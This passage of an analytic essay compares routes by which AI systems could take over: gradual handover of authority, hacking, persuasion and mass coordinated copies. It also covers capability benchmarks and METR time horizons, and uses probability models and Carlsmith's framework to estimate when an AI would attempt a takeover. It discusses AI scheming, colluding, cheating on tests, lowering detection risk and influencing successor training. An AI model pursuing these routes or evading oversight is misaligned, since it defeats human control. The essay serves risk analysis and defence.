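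Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. The comparison is imperfect, because Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers, while an automated state might not need its citizens for those jobs.

They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them used to have trouble spreading, because only those people could pass them on. AIs could keep such ideas going without human believers.

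Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on the state, which would gain power over them just when it needed them less. In the milder version, people are comfortable but have little say in how society develops. In the worst version, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

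People might hope to keep control by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership is not enough. Its example is England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting in a strong position. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example can't show what would happen to owners whose rivals were AIs.

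*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a serious weakness if the process takes decades. Mass unemployment could bring down governments, and their successors might restrict AI long before people lost the power to do so.

### Strategy and drift

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require any AI to have a plan, unlike the case in which an AI strategically behaves well while it waits for people to automate the army. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

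An AI's strategy to gain authority and a gradual drift of authority to AIs could look the same for twenty years. The difference would appear when people tried to take a decision back. An AI with a strategy would resist if it thought it could win. In a drift, the AIs might return the decision as soon as someone asked, but whoever asked would lose money or power by taking it back.

Tests for hidden goals might reveal an AI's strategy to gain authority, but they would not detect a gradual handover of authority in which every AI did what its owner wanted. To stop that handover, people would have to change the incentives that lead companies and governments to let AI make their decisions.

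A drift ends in an AI takeover if AIs end up in charge with goals that people reject, such as increasing a measure of prosperity that no longer reflects how well anyone lives. If the AIs still followed people's instructions but people couldn't agree on new ones, the failure would be political, not an AI takeover. A drift can also make a takeover strategy much easier, because people may already have given a misaligned AI most of what it needs.

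### Taking authority back

People can often withdraw authority they have granted to AI. A minister can ignore an AI adviser, and an army can ground its drones. This is a strong objection to takeover by this route while AIs do only a few jobs and people can still do those jobs instead. The objection weakens as people depend more on AI, compete harder with each other, and lose the skills to replace it.

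Dependence on AI can grow quickly. If a military unit reassigned its staff after an agent cut a task from 100 hours to 15, the unit would need nearly seven times as many staff hours to do the task without the agent. One unit could borrow people for this, but a country might not be able to find enough people for every office at once. Withdrawing AI from one office at a time would be sensible if people had handed over authority gradually and the AIs had no plan to take it. If the AIs did have a plan, this would be risky because the first withdrawals would warn the remaining AIs.

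Competition makes it harder to take authority back from AI. Christiano expects countries that restrict AI to fall behind economically and militarily. They have more time to negotiate if they fall behind slowly. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and the more cautious country grows by 3% a year. If its rival grows by 6% a year, the rival will be twice as large after about 24 years. If the rival grows by 30% a year, it will be twice as large after about three years.

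Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies, because those that insist on human oversight may lose to those that don't. But oversight also prevents expensive mistakes. A bank that lets an AI approve loans by itself saves on salaries but loses money if the AI lends to people who don't repay. Laws can require every bank to keep human oversight, but banks in other countries might not have to follow them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI's influence would need international cooperation, and even then would probably only delay the problem.

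People may start to lose skills before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that students and employers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. If people in a profession work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and nobody new joins, a quarter of them will have retired after ten years and half after twenty. The argument rests on incentives rather than measurements of lost skill. Governments could pay people to stay in practice, but this would cost money every year and look wasteful until someone needed their skills.

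People also have to notice in time that they are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. None of these measures would show exactly when people could no longer take back control. A government could still decide in advance at what levels it would stop handing over authority, so that it stops while it still has officials who can do the work themselves.

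## How the routes compare in the capability they require

An AI too weak for one route to takeover may be strong enough for another, because the routes differ in how much skill, how many copies of the AI, how much access and how much human help they need. The table lists them roughly from most to least skill required. Entries marked with a dagger (†) are judgements, and the others follow from how the route works, a test or a historical case.

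| Route | Peak skill | Copies | Access | Human help | Time | Chance of early detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior technology | Beyond the best research institutions | Thousands† | Laboratories, perhaps factories | Laboratory staff and suppliers, until robots replace them | Years† | Medium, or high if it needs factories† |
| Strategy and persuasion | Clearly above the best politicians and organisations† | A few† | Regular contact with powerful people | A great deal, from people in office | Years† | Medium† |
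| Break-ins alone | Above the best human teams† | Thousands† | The internet, plus insiders for isolated systems | Little, apart from those insiders | Hours to get in, months or more to gain control† | High† |
| Large numbers acting together | A good remote worker's | Millions† | Ordinary jobs and a base people can't shut down | Some allies | Years† | Medium† |
| Authority people hand over | Enough to get and keep the job | As many as the jobs require | Weapons, budgets and offices | Nearly everything, freely given | Years to decades† | Low† |

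The technology route ranks highest for skill because the AI has to outdo the world's research. Strategy comes next because governments can change the rules when they are losing, although Kokotajlo's reading of Cortés suggests that a fairly small advantage might be enough. Break-ins could well rank above strategy, since nobody knows how much skill it would take to seize several countries' weapons and keep them. The two lowest rankings are more certain because, on those routes, other copies or people supply what a single AI lacks.

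Estimates of how many copies of an AI each route needs are mostly guesses. One copy acting as an adviser can try to sway a minister, while thousands of copies can easily share the work of research or hacking. Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of AIs acting together, but a few thousand in the right jobs might be enough. The routes also differ in how much access the AI has at the start, from the least when it has to hack its way in to the most when people have already put it in charge of something.

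People do almost everything for an AI that takes over by being handed authority, and very little for one that relies on break-ins. It is hard to estimate how long each route would take. GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened test network in hours, but that is weak evidence of how long it would take to gain control of a country. Being handed authority is probably the slowest route, because people set the pace.

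An AI that waits for authority is the hardest to detect, because it does nothing suspicious until the end. Break-ins are the easiest to detect, since the owner of a hijacked arsenal would soon notice. In a plot among a million copies, any copy could inform on the others, but none of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack warned anyone, so the risk of detection seems medium rather than high.

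### What can replace skill

Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Even excellent protein design skills, for example, don't make an AI more dangerous if it can't get a protein made. Greater numbers, more access and more time can weaken the same constraints that skill does, within limits.

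If an attack works one time in a hundred, an AI that makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But an AI's failures often have the same cause. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts solved about two-thirds of the tasks, but would have solved 98% if each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success. Extra copies of an AI therefore help most when they can try different targets, as a thief can.

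Numbers also help only if the work can be divided. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. Writing to a million voters is easy to divide, unlike keeping one general deceived for three years.

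Repeated attempts also increase the risk of discovery. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of ending the whole campaign, the chance of eventual success is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, the AI succeeds about 9% of the time. If it becomes ten times as skilled, so that *p* is 10%, its chance rises to 53%. If its skill stays the same but discovery becomes ten times less likely, so that *d* is 1%, its chance rises to 50%. Access can make discovery less likely. For example, an agent that already maintains a company's servers has an ordinary reason to log in to them, whereas a stranger's login would set off an alarm.

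An AI that waits ten years for people to automate the army doesn't need the skill to build its own, but its developer may replace it in the meantime. If the developer replaces its model every year, and each new model has an 80% chance of sharing its predecessor's goals, the chance that the original goals survive ten replacements is about 11%. Waiting therefore works much better for an AI that can influence how its successors are trained.

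AI agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to OpenAI data reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An escaped AI might need the second skill to keep its own copies running, unless it could use software written by others. In November 2025 METR noted that agents could solve hard coding problems that take people an hour, yet make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An AI whose plan requires several skills can fail because it is weak in one of them, even if it is good at the rest.

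### The same AI in two positions

Suppose an AI has only the skills of a good remote worker. One copy runs on its developer's computer, with no internet connection, and answers questions from a few engineers. Running day and night, it works about as many hours as four full-time employees. It can't earn money, copy itself or contact anyone else. Its best option is to persuade an engineer to help it, or to hide something harmful in code that the engineer will run elsewhere. If the engineer notices, they can shut it down and lose very little.

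Now suppose that a million copies of the same AI work in companies and armed forces, doing as many hours as more than four million full-time employees. Some pay suppliers and run data centres, some fly drones, and a thousand help to train the developer's next model. Switching them all off would stop payrolls and ground part of the air force. Each copy is no cleverer than the one on the engineer's computer, but people have already given these copies money, computing power and a way to act on the physical world. To take over, they would still have to avoid discovery, defeat or prevent resistance, and keep their hardware working afterwards.

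Control requires both enough copies of an AI to run a society and access to critical systems. A million copies in a sealed data centre could do a great deal of research, but they would still need someone to build what they designed. A single copy in control of a nuclear arsenal could cause a catastrophe, but it would then have no way to govern the survivors.

The example assumes that the copies share a goal and cooperate, and that one model is good enough for all these jobs. If a different company's model flew the drones, the copies would have to persuade it to cooperate or do without the drones.

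### Sorting takeovers by speed, number and goals

Another common way to sort takeover scenarios is by how suddenly AI improves, how many AIs take part, and what they want. If AI improves suddenly, a single system has to seize power starting with almost no resources, so it must be extraordinarily capable. If AI improves over years, people may give it factories, money and drones first, and it then needs much less skill. But a slow takeover requires people to keep handing over resources after the early failures. The usual explanation for why they would is competition between companies or countries. The less they compete and the better their decisions, the more capable an AI has to be to take over.

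A lone AI has to overcome both people and any rival AIs, while AIs that cooperate can combine their abilities, so each needs less capability. The AIs' goals also affect how soon they can act. An AI that wants the world to look good to its supervisors has to fool them thoroughly or take control of the cameras and reports they rely on. An AI that only wants power has to keep people from taking it back, which it may be able to do earlier.

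*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes harm that AI causes by succeeding at something people don't want from harm it causes by failing at something they do want. Most routes to takeover depend on the AI succeeding. But in a gradual handover, people could lose control to AIs that are bad at judging whether their decisions help anyone.

### Sorting by severity and persistence

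Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts outcomes instead of methods. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Stix and colleagues then placed these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and defined three degrees:

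- Deviation causes limited harm that people can easily contain, below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. All four strict scenarios ended in extinction, though these may be over-represented because the cost of extinction is easier to estimate than that of most other outcomes.

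The classification usefully distinguishes between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters, but it is less useful for a bloodless takeover. Stix and colleagues measured both severity and persistence by the same estimate of economic damage, so the two scales can't vary independently. Even an AI that took permanent control of a booming economy might cause little measurable damage. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain.

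Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities would let an AI cause a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or what level would be dangerous. They recommend limiting an AI's access, which people can do without settling those questions. For example, an army could let an AI transcribe old documents but not choose targets, and give it only the tools and permissions the job requires. Stix and colleagues expect pressure to loosen these limits as wider permissions become more profitable, and they think a very capable AI might persuade people to remove them.

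### TakeOverBench and the list of dangerous capabilities

TakeOverBench, a website run by the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group Pause AI, links takeover scenarios to test results. It starts from nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in 2023. The scores below come from the site's *Benchmarks* page as of April 2026.

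| Capability | What it includes | Test and best score |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws without detection | CyBench, 55% |
| Deception | Making people believe false things | None listed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing beliefs and getting people to act against their inclinations | MakeMeSay, 60% |
| Political strategy | Gaining and using influence among many people | ForecastBench, 23% |
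| Weapons acquisition | Making weapons or helping others make them | ChemBench, 66%; Virology Capability Test, 48% |
| Long-horizon planning | Carrying out plans with many dependent steps and adapting them | METR's time horizon, 12% |
| AI development | Building or improving AI systems | MLE-bench, 61% |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model and telling tests from real use | Situational Awareness Dataset, 85% |
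| Self-proliferation | Escaping, obtaining resources and running elsewhere | RepliBench, 68% |

The percentages aren't comparable, because a score of 60% on one test may be close to dangerous while 85% on another may be harmless. The persuasion and self-proliferation scores were also badly out of date. They were 13 months old, and AI has since out-argued champion debaters and copied models across test networks. ForecastBench is a weak measure of political strategy, because someone can be good at predicting an election without being able to win one. Nearly every route also depends on deception, but the website lists no test for it.

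TakeOverBench describes four scenarios. Takeover with weapons of mass destruction needs seven capabilities, takeover by persuasion six, and collusion between AIs in powerful positions three. These counts broadly agree with the ordering by skill. Takeover by self-improvement needs only one capability, AI development, but at an extremely high level, so the number of capabilities a route needs is a poor guide to how demanding it is. None of the four relies on break-ins alone or on a handover of authority without a plot.

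Researchers may eventually agree on a better set of scenarios. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a systematic review of how people think AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how they classify the possibilities. In May 2026 the organisers were still collecting documents and asking experts what they had missed.

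### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of how much AI can do by itself. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

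METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, gives each task to the AI six times, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR expects an AI's 80% horizon to be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which makes *b* about 1. An AI with a 40-hour horizon would then complete 80% of ten-hour tasks. If the curve still held at very high reliability, the AI would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more short tasks to measure one.

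In 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tests were unreliable above that level.

Cheating makes the figure even less certain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. An AI attempting a takeover would be free to cheat, so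 the lower figure could understate the danger. But finding an answer key wouldn't help an AI take over a government, because no such key exists.

METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete now doubles every 3.6 months, but no model met METR's standard on work that requires judgement.

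### The 40-hour figure

A working week is also the level at which a METR researcher suggested people should start to worry. TakeOverBench originally counted an eight-hour horizon as 100% on its planning scale. The researcher objected that eight hours was too low for takeover and described 40 hours as METR's working lower bound, then softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold. TakeOverBench adopted the 40-hour figure in January 2026, which cut the score for a 4.8-hour horizon from 60% to 12%. The score therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has tested.

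The 40-hour guess concerned two developments that METR treats as precursors to takeover. In one, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off an intelligence explosion. In the other, AI obtains and defends the resources to survive without people. In November 2025 METR thought a horizon below 20 hours was too short for either. The researcher reasoned that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week. An AI with a 40-hour horizon would also have to make up for its weaknesses in dealing with opponents and other agents, perhaps through its speed and numbers.

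If Faisal's account is right, the best models have now reached the threshold. This is a good reason to test them more thoroughly for both precursors, but it doesn't show they could take over. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and no opponent, and a computer can usually check the answer. METR says horizons probably differ enormously between kinds of work.

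Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. On METR's curve, those results correspond to a horizon of roughly three hours, up from about one. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the comparison with March is rough. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI can do. He adds that OpenAI's own horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

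Naam's objection is strong for the routes that involve years of dealing with people, because that work is even messier than research. It is weaker for break-ins, where an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked. By OpenAI's figures, the horizon for 50% success has also about tripled since March, so even if it is much shorter than METR's estimate, it is growing quickly.

### Which routes people can test

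Researchers have the best tests for break-ins, though even these omit skilled defenders and isolated military systems. They can also test self-proliferation, which supports most of the other routes. They have good experiments on persuasion in single conversations, but no test of whether an AI could influence an official for years.

On the technological route, people can measure how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a METR investigation at Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. This figure isn't directly comparable with METR's tenfold threshold, which concerns the speed of researchers, not overall progress. OpenAI staff still credit people with most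 of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. No test covers the later steps, in which an AI invents a device and gets someone to build it.

No standard test exists for collusion among large numbers of AIs. Much of the best evidence came by accident from the attack on Hugging Face, which a company could repeat deliberately on an isolated network with models from several developers. A skill test would miss most of the danger when people hand authority to an AI, because the AI needs only enough skill to get the job. It would be most useful to measure the AI's access. For example, an army could record which weapons an AI can fire without approval, which model controls each one, and how long soldiers would need to take over from the AI.

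The tests are therefore weakest for the two routes that require the least skill from each AI. A developer could show that its model is far from inventing a superweapon and still know very little about what a million copies would do in the jobs customers give them.

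## What the ordering changes in a risk estimate

A developer who shows that a model can't invent a superweapon has ruled out one route to takeover, but the model might still be capable enough for another. The danger begins when a model can take the least demanding route that is open. Many people who reject the idea of AI takeover are rejecting Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story. They may well be right about the chemistry, but their objection has little bearing on a scenario in which a million AIs already run payrolls and fly drones, because those AIs wouldn't need nanotechnology.

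Even if governments never let an AI command their weapons, that wouldn't stop a superintelligence from designing its own.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala calls a risk disjunctive if any one of several possible events would be enough to cause disaster. He was partly answering critics who complained that takeover stories contain too many specific details. He agrees that each added detail, such as how the AI escapes or whom it bribes, makes a story less likely, but argues that the danger doesn't depend on any one story being true.

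Sotala thinks that crucial capabilities, the skills that make an AI dangerous even without superintelligence, could emerge at any point between today's "narrow" AI and superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) has a similar central theme, that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human level.

This idea also answers the objection that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence isn't a single quantity. Sotala replies that an AI would have to excel only at the skills that matter for the harm in question. Anyone who makes this argument must then specify which skills are enough, and at what level. Stix and colleagues found that researchers don't agree on either.

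Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. They point out that survival logically requires preventing all five. But this doesn't show how likely each one is, and it makes sense to put more effort into preventing the more likely ones.

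### Combining the chances

Suppose a misaligned AI tries to take over. It has a 5% chance of succeeding through superior technology, 10% through strategy and persuasion, and 15% through large numbers of copies acting together. These figures are only illustrations. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85) = 27.3%

But the routes might not be independent. Perhaps any AI that could win through technology could also win through strategy, and any that could win through strategy could also win through numbers. The combined chance would then be only 15%, because the less likely routes would work only when the most likely one would too. At the other extreme, if no two routes ever worked in the same circumstances, the chances would add up to 30%.

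| How the successes overlap | All three routes | Technology route closed | Large-numbers route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each success implies the next | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Independent | 27.3% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Never possible together | 30% | 25% | 15% |

In this example, refuting the nanotechnology story therefore lowers the risk estimate by at most five percentage points, and may not lower it at all. Closing the large-numbers route lowers it by between five and fifteen points.

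The truth probably lies between the first two rows. An AI that can outdo the world's scientists is likely to be good at planning too, but it might have few copies and no allies. One route can also lead into another. Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually acquired much power might then find a way to become far more powerful.

### Shared causes

Several routes may also succeed or fail together because they depend on the same conditions. If AI companies have poor security, an AI can steal computing power, hide copies of itself and read the emails of people it wants to blackmail.

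If security is terrible in one of five equally likely futures, the three routes might have chances of 25%, 50% and 75% in that future and never work in the other four. The average chances are still 5%, 10% and 15%, but the chance that at least one route works is 18.1%. Someone who assumed the routes were independent would calculate 27.3%, overestimating the risk by about half. They would also miss the most useful fact, that good security would remove the danger completely.

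Motive is another shared cause, since every route that involves a plan needs an AI that wants to carry it out. If the chance that such an AI exists is 20%, the 27.3% becomes about 5.5% overall. An easy mistake is to multiply each route's chance by 20% and then combine the routes as if they were independent. Here that gives 5.9%, which is close because the chances are small. But if each of the three routes had a 50% chance given such an AI, the same mistake would give 27.1% instead of the correct 17.5%.

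### Multiplying the steps of one story

A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by breaking a single story into many steps. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has about an 11% chance. That may be a fair estimate for that exact story, but it is too low for takeover in general.

The steps in a takeover plan aren't independent. An AI that has already completed nine of ten steps is probably very capable, so its chance at the tenth is higher than it looked at the start. It can also change its plan. If a technician refuses a bribe, the AI can try to steal the password instead. With two independent ways to complete each step, each with an 80% chance of success, every step has a 96% chance and all ten together have about a 66% chance.

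Takeover stories can also leave out necessary steps. For example, a story that ends when the AI wins the war leaves out keeping the hardware running, and the estimated probability of that route should account for this step too.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

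- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- In a cultural plateau, people ban research that would make it powerful enough.
- With alignment, powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure. They estimate each chance on the assumption that the earlier protections have already failed, which deals with part of the problem of shared causes. They try out several sets of guesses:

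| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

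"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the chance of AI destroying humanity is significant, perhaps at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough would still need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if it does to get below 5%. This is a good argument against being casually certain of survival. But the pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, so the calculation mostly shows how much disagreements about four probabilities grow when the probabilities are multiplied.

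The figures also don't measure the chance of takeover. They cover thousands of years, and they leave out a future where AIs hold political power but people remain fairly free in their personal lives. That future could count as a takeover under the definition used here.

The ordering of routes matters most for the technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of human-level AIs controlling much of the economy and many weapons could be a threat without any superintelligence. Progress would therefore have to stall much earlier to keep people safe. Suppose progress has a 50% chance of stalling before superintelligence, but only a 10% chance of stalling before human level. If the other three protections each have a 50% chance of working, counting the less demanding routes raises the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 11.25%.

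That increase may be too big, because human-level AIs should be easier to supervise than superintelligent ones. If oversight works 75% of the time in the futures where AI stalls between the two levels, the total is 8.75%. A less demanding route adds less to the risk if people have better defences against it.

### How the odds affect an AI's reasons to try

So far, the estimate has treated the AI's motive as a fixed number. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that this motive depends partly on the AI's chance of success. If so, opening another route to takeover can lead an AI that would have behaved well to rebel.

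Carlsmith starts with what an AI would need before it could rationally try to take over. It has to be able to make plans and stick to them. It also has to care about results in the world over a long enough period. An AI that wants only to fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that would take a year.

Its decision then depends on five things: how much it values what it could do with the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, how good its best harmless alternative is, and how likely it is to succeed. In a simple form, the AI tries if its chance of success is greater than

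(*B* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

where *S* is the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting its dislike of the methods, *F* is the value of a failed attempt, and *B* is the value of behaving well.

Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *B* is 20. The AI then attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20%. If its only route has a 15% chance, it behaves well. If a second route opens with an independent 10% chance, and the AI can switch to it when the first fails unnoticed, its overall chance rises to 23.5%, so it tries. Adding a route that works only one time in ten has raised the risk from zero to 23.5%, and closing that route would return the risk to zero.

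People can also change the other numbers. If they offered the AI a better life for behaving well, so that *B* rose to 30, it would need a 30% chance of success. If they instead made failure worse for it, so that *F* fell to −20, it would need about 33%.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely heavily on an AI so capable that it could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure. If people have trained it not to lie, it can find a plan that doesn't involve lying. An AI with only a few routes to takeover has fewer ways to work around its training, so even fairly crude training against hacking and deception might stop it.

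A more pessimistic reader, replying to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, expected such AIs to see almost no value in any harmless alternative, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. If *B* and *F* are both zero, any chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile for the AI. Deterrence might still work, since lowering *F* to −20 would raise the chance the AI needs to about 17%. Cappelen and colleagues, answering their own critics, doubt that people could deter AIs far more powerful than humans. That doubt is weaker for human-level AIs, which still need people to keep their electricity on.

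Carlsmith treats the AI as weighing its options rationally and estimating its chances fairly well, though he acknowledges that real AIs may not decide like this. An AI as overconfident as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might attempt a takeover that has a 2% chance of succeeding because it thinks the chance is 40%.

### Failed attempts and early warning

The most hopeful consequence of the ordering is that people may get a warning before a stronger AI arrives. If some routes are open to weaker AIs, some of them may attempt a takeover before they are capable enough to succeed. Such an attempt would probably fail, and people could learn from it. But even a failed attempt could do great harm. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AIs rebel early for fear of rivals and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

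The absence of failed attempts is weak evidence of safety. People would see no failed attempts if no AI wanted power, but also if some AIs did and were waiting for people to give them more authority. Many attempts might also not look like takeover attempts. Carlsmith notes that an AI might at first want only somewhat more freedom or a better chance of survival.

Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the most likely ways for people to agree on a ban. They imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI that could have destroyed a small city. Nobody is hurt, so there is no ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use each accident or near miss to win restrictions on dangerous research. They don't conclude that people should stop preventing accidents.

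They add that people who favour this approach may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents over licensing models beforehand, because licensing prevents more accidents. This seems unwise if the accident could be an irreversible takeover. Publicising near misses would give people much of the same information with far less harm. But someone has to recognise the near miss first, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.

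### Defences that help against several routes

In the earlier example with independent routes, a defence that halved the chance of each route would cut the total risk from 27.3% to 14.3%. Closing the most likely route would cut it to 14.5%. A partial defence against every route can therefore reduce the total risk about as much as a perfect defence against the most likely one, and it may be easier to build.

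Audits for hidden goals are the broadest defence against deliberate takeover, because an AI that has no goal of gaining power won't look for a route to it. Good security at AI companies and limits on what AIs can access each help against several routes. People who can still do essential jobs without AI can switch off a suspect model, whichever route it is taking.

Other defences are narrower. Guarding dangerous pathogens, for example, does little to stop an AI that already commands an army. But it protects people from terrorists and natural outbreaks as well as from AI, so it can be worth the money even if an AI takeover is very unlikely.

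Closing the least demanding route may only delay a takeover, because AIs keep improving and may soon be capable of the next route. Suppose the next route needs an AI that can complete tasks eight times as long. If the length of the tasks AIs can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest, closing the easier route delays a takeover by about 11 months. That delay is useful if people spend it building defences against the next route. An audit that found and removed the AI's hidden goal could give longer protection if it also worked on later models.

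### Baum's comparison, and what has changed

Another way to estimate the risk is to compare what AIs can do with what a takeover would need. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, did this for the language models of the time. He took Bostrom's six superpowers, added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic, and expressed the risk as

*R* = *P*<sub>T</sub> × *P*<sub>K</sub>

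where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the chance that the AI is able to take over and *P*<sub>K</sub> is the chance of a takeover catastrophe if it is able. He did not put numbers on either, but judged *P*<sub>T</sub> to be low and perhaps very low.

Strategy was the models' most important weakness. In one test Baum cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense when its words are reversed, like "Alice likes Bob". It offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". The models were better at manipulating people. One reportedly persuaded a worker to solve an online test for it by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight.

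| Ability | What Baum found in 2024 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | Gains in narrow areas, while people did the leading research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under supervision |
| Strategy | Poor at basic planning | Can complete software tasks that take a person about a week, but untested on plans lasting years |
| Manipulating people | Promising, with some deception in games | Out-argued champion debaters in text |
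| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Took over a hardened test network without human help |
| Inventing technology | A tool for human scientists | Original mathematics, but no sign of getting a new device built |
| Earning money | Promising, though AI companies were losing money | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours |

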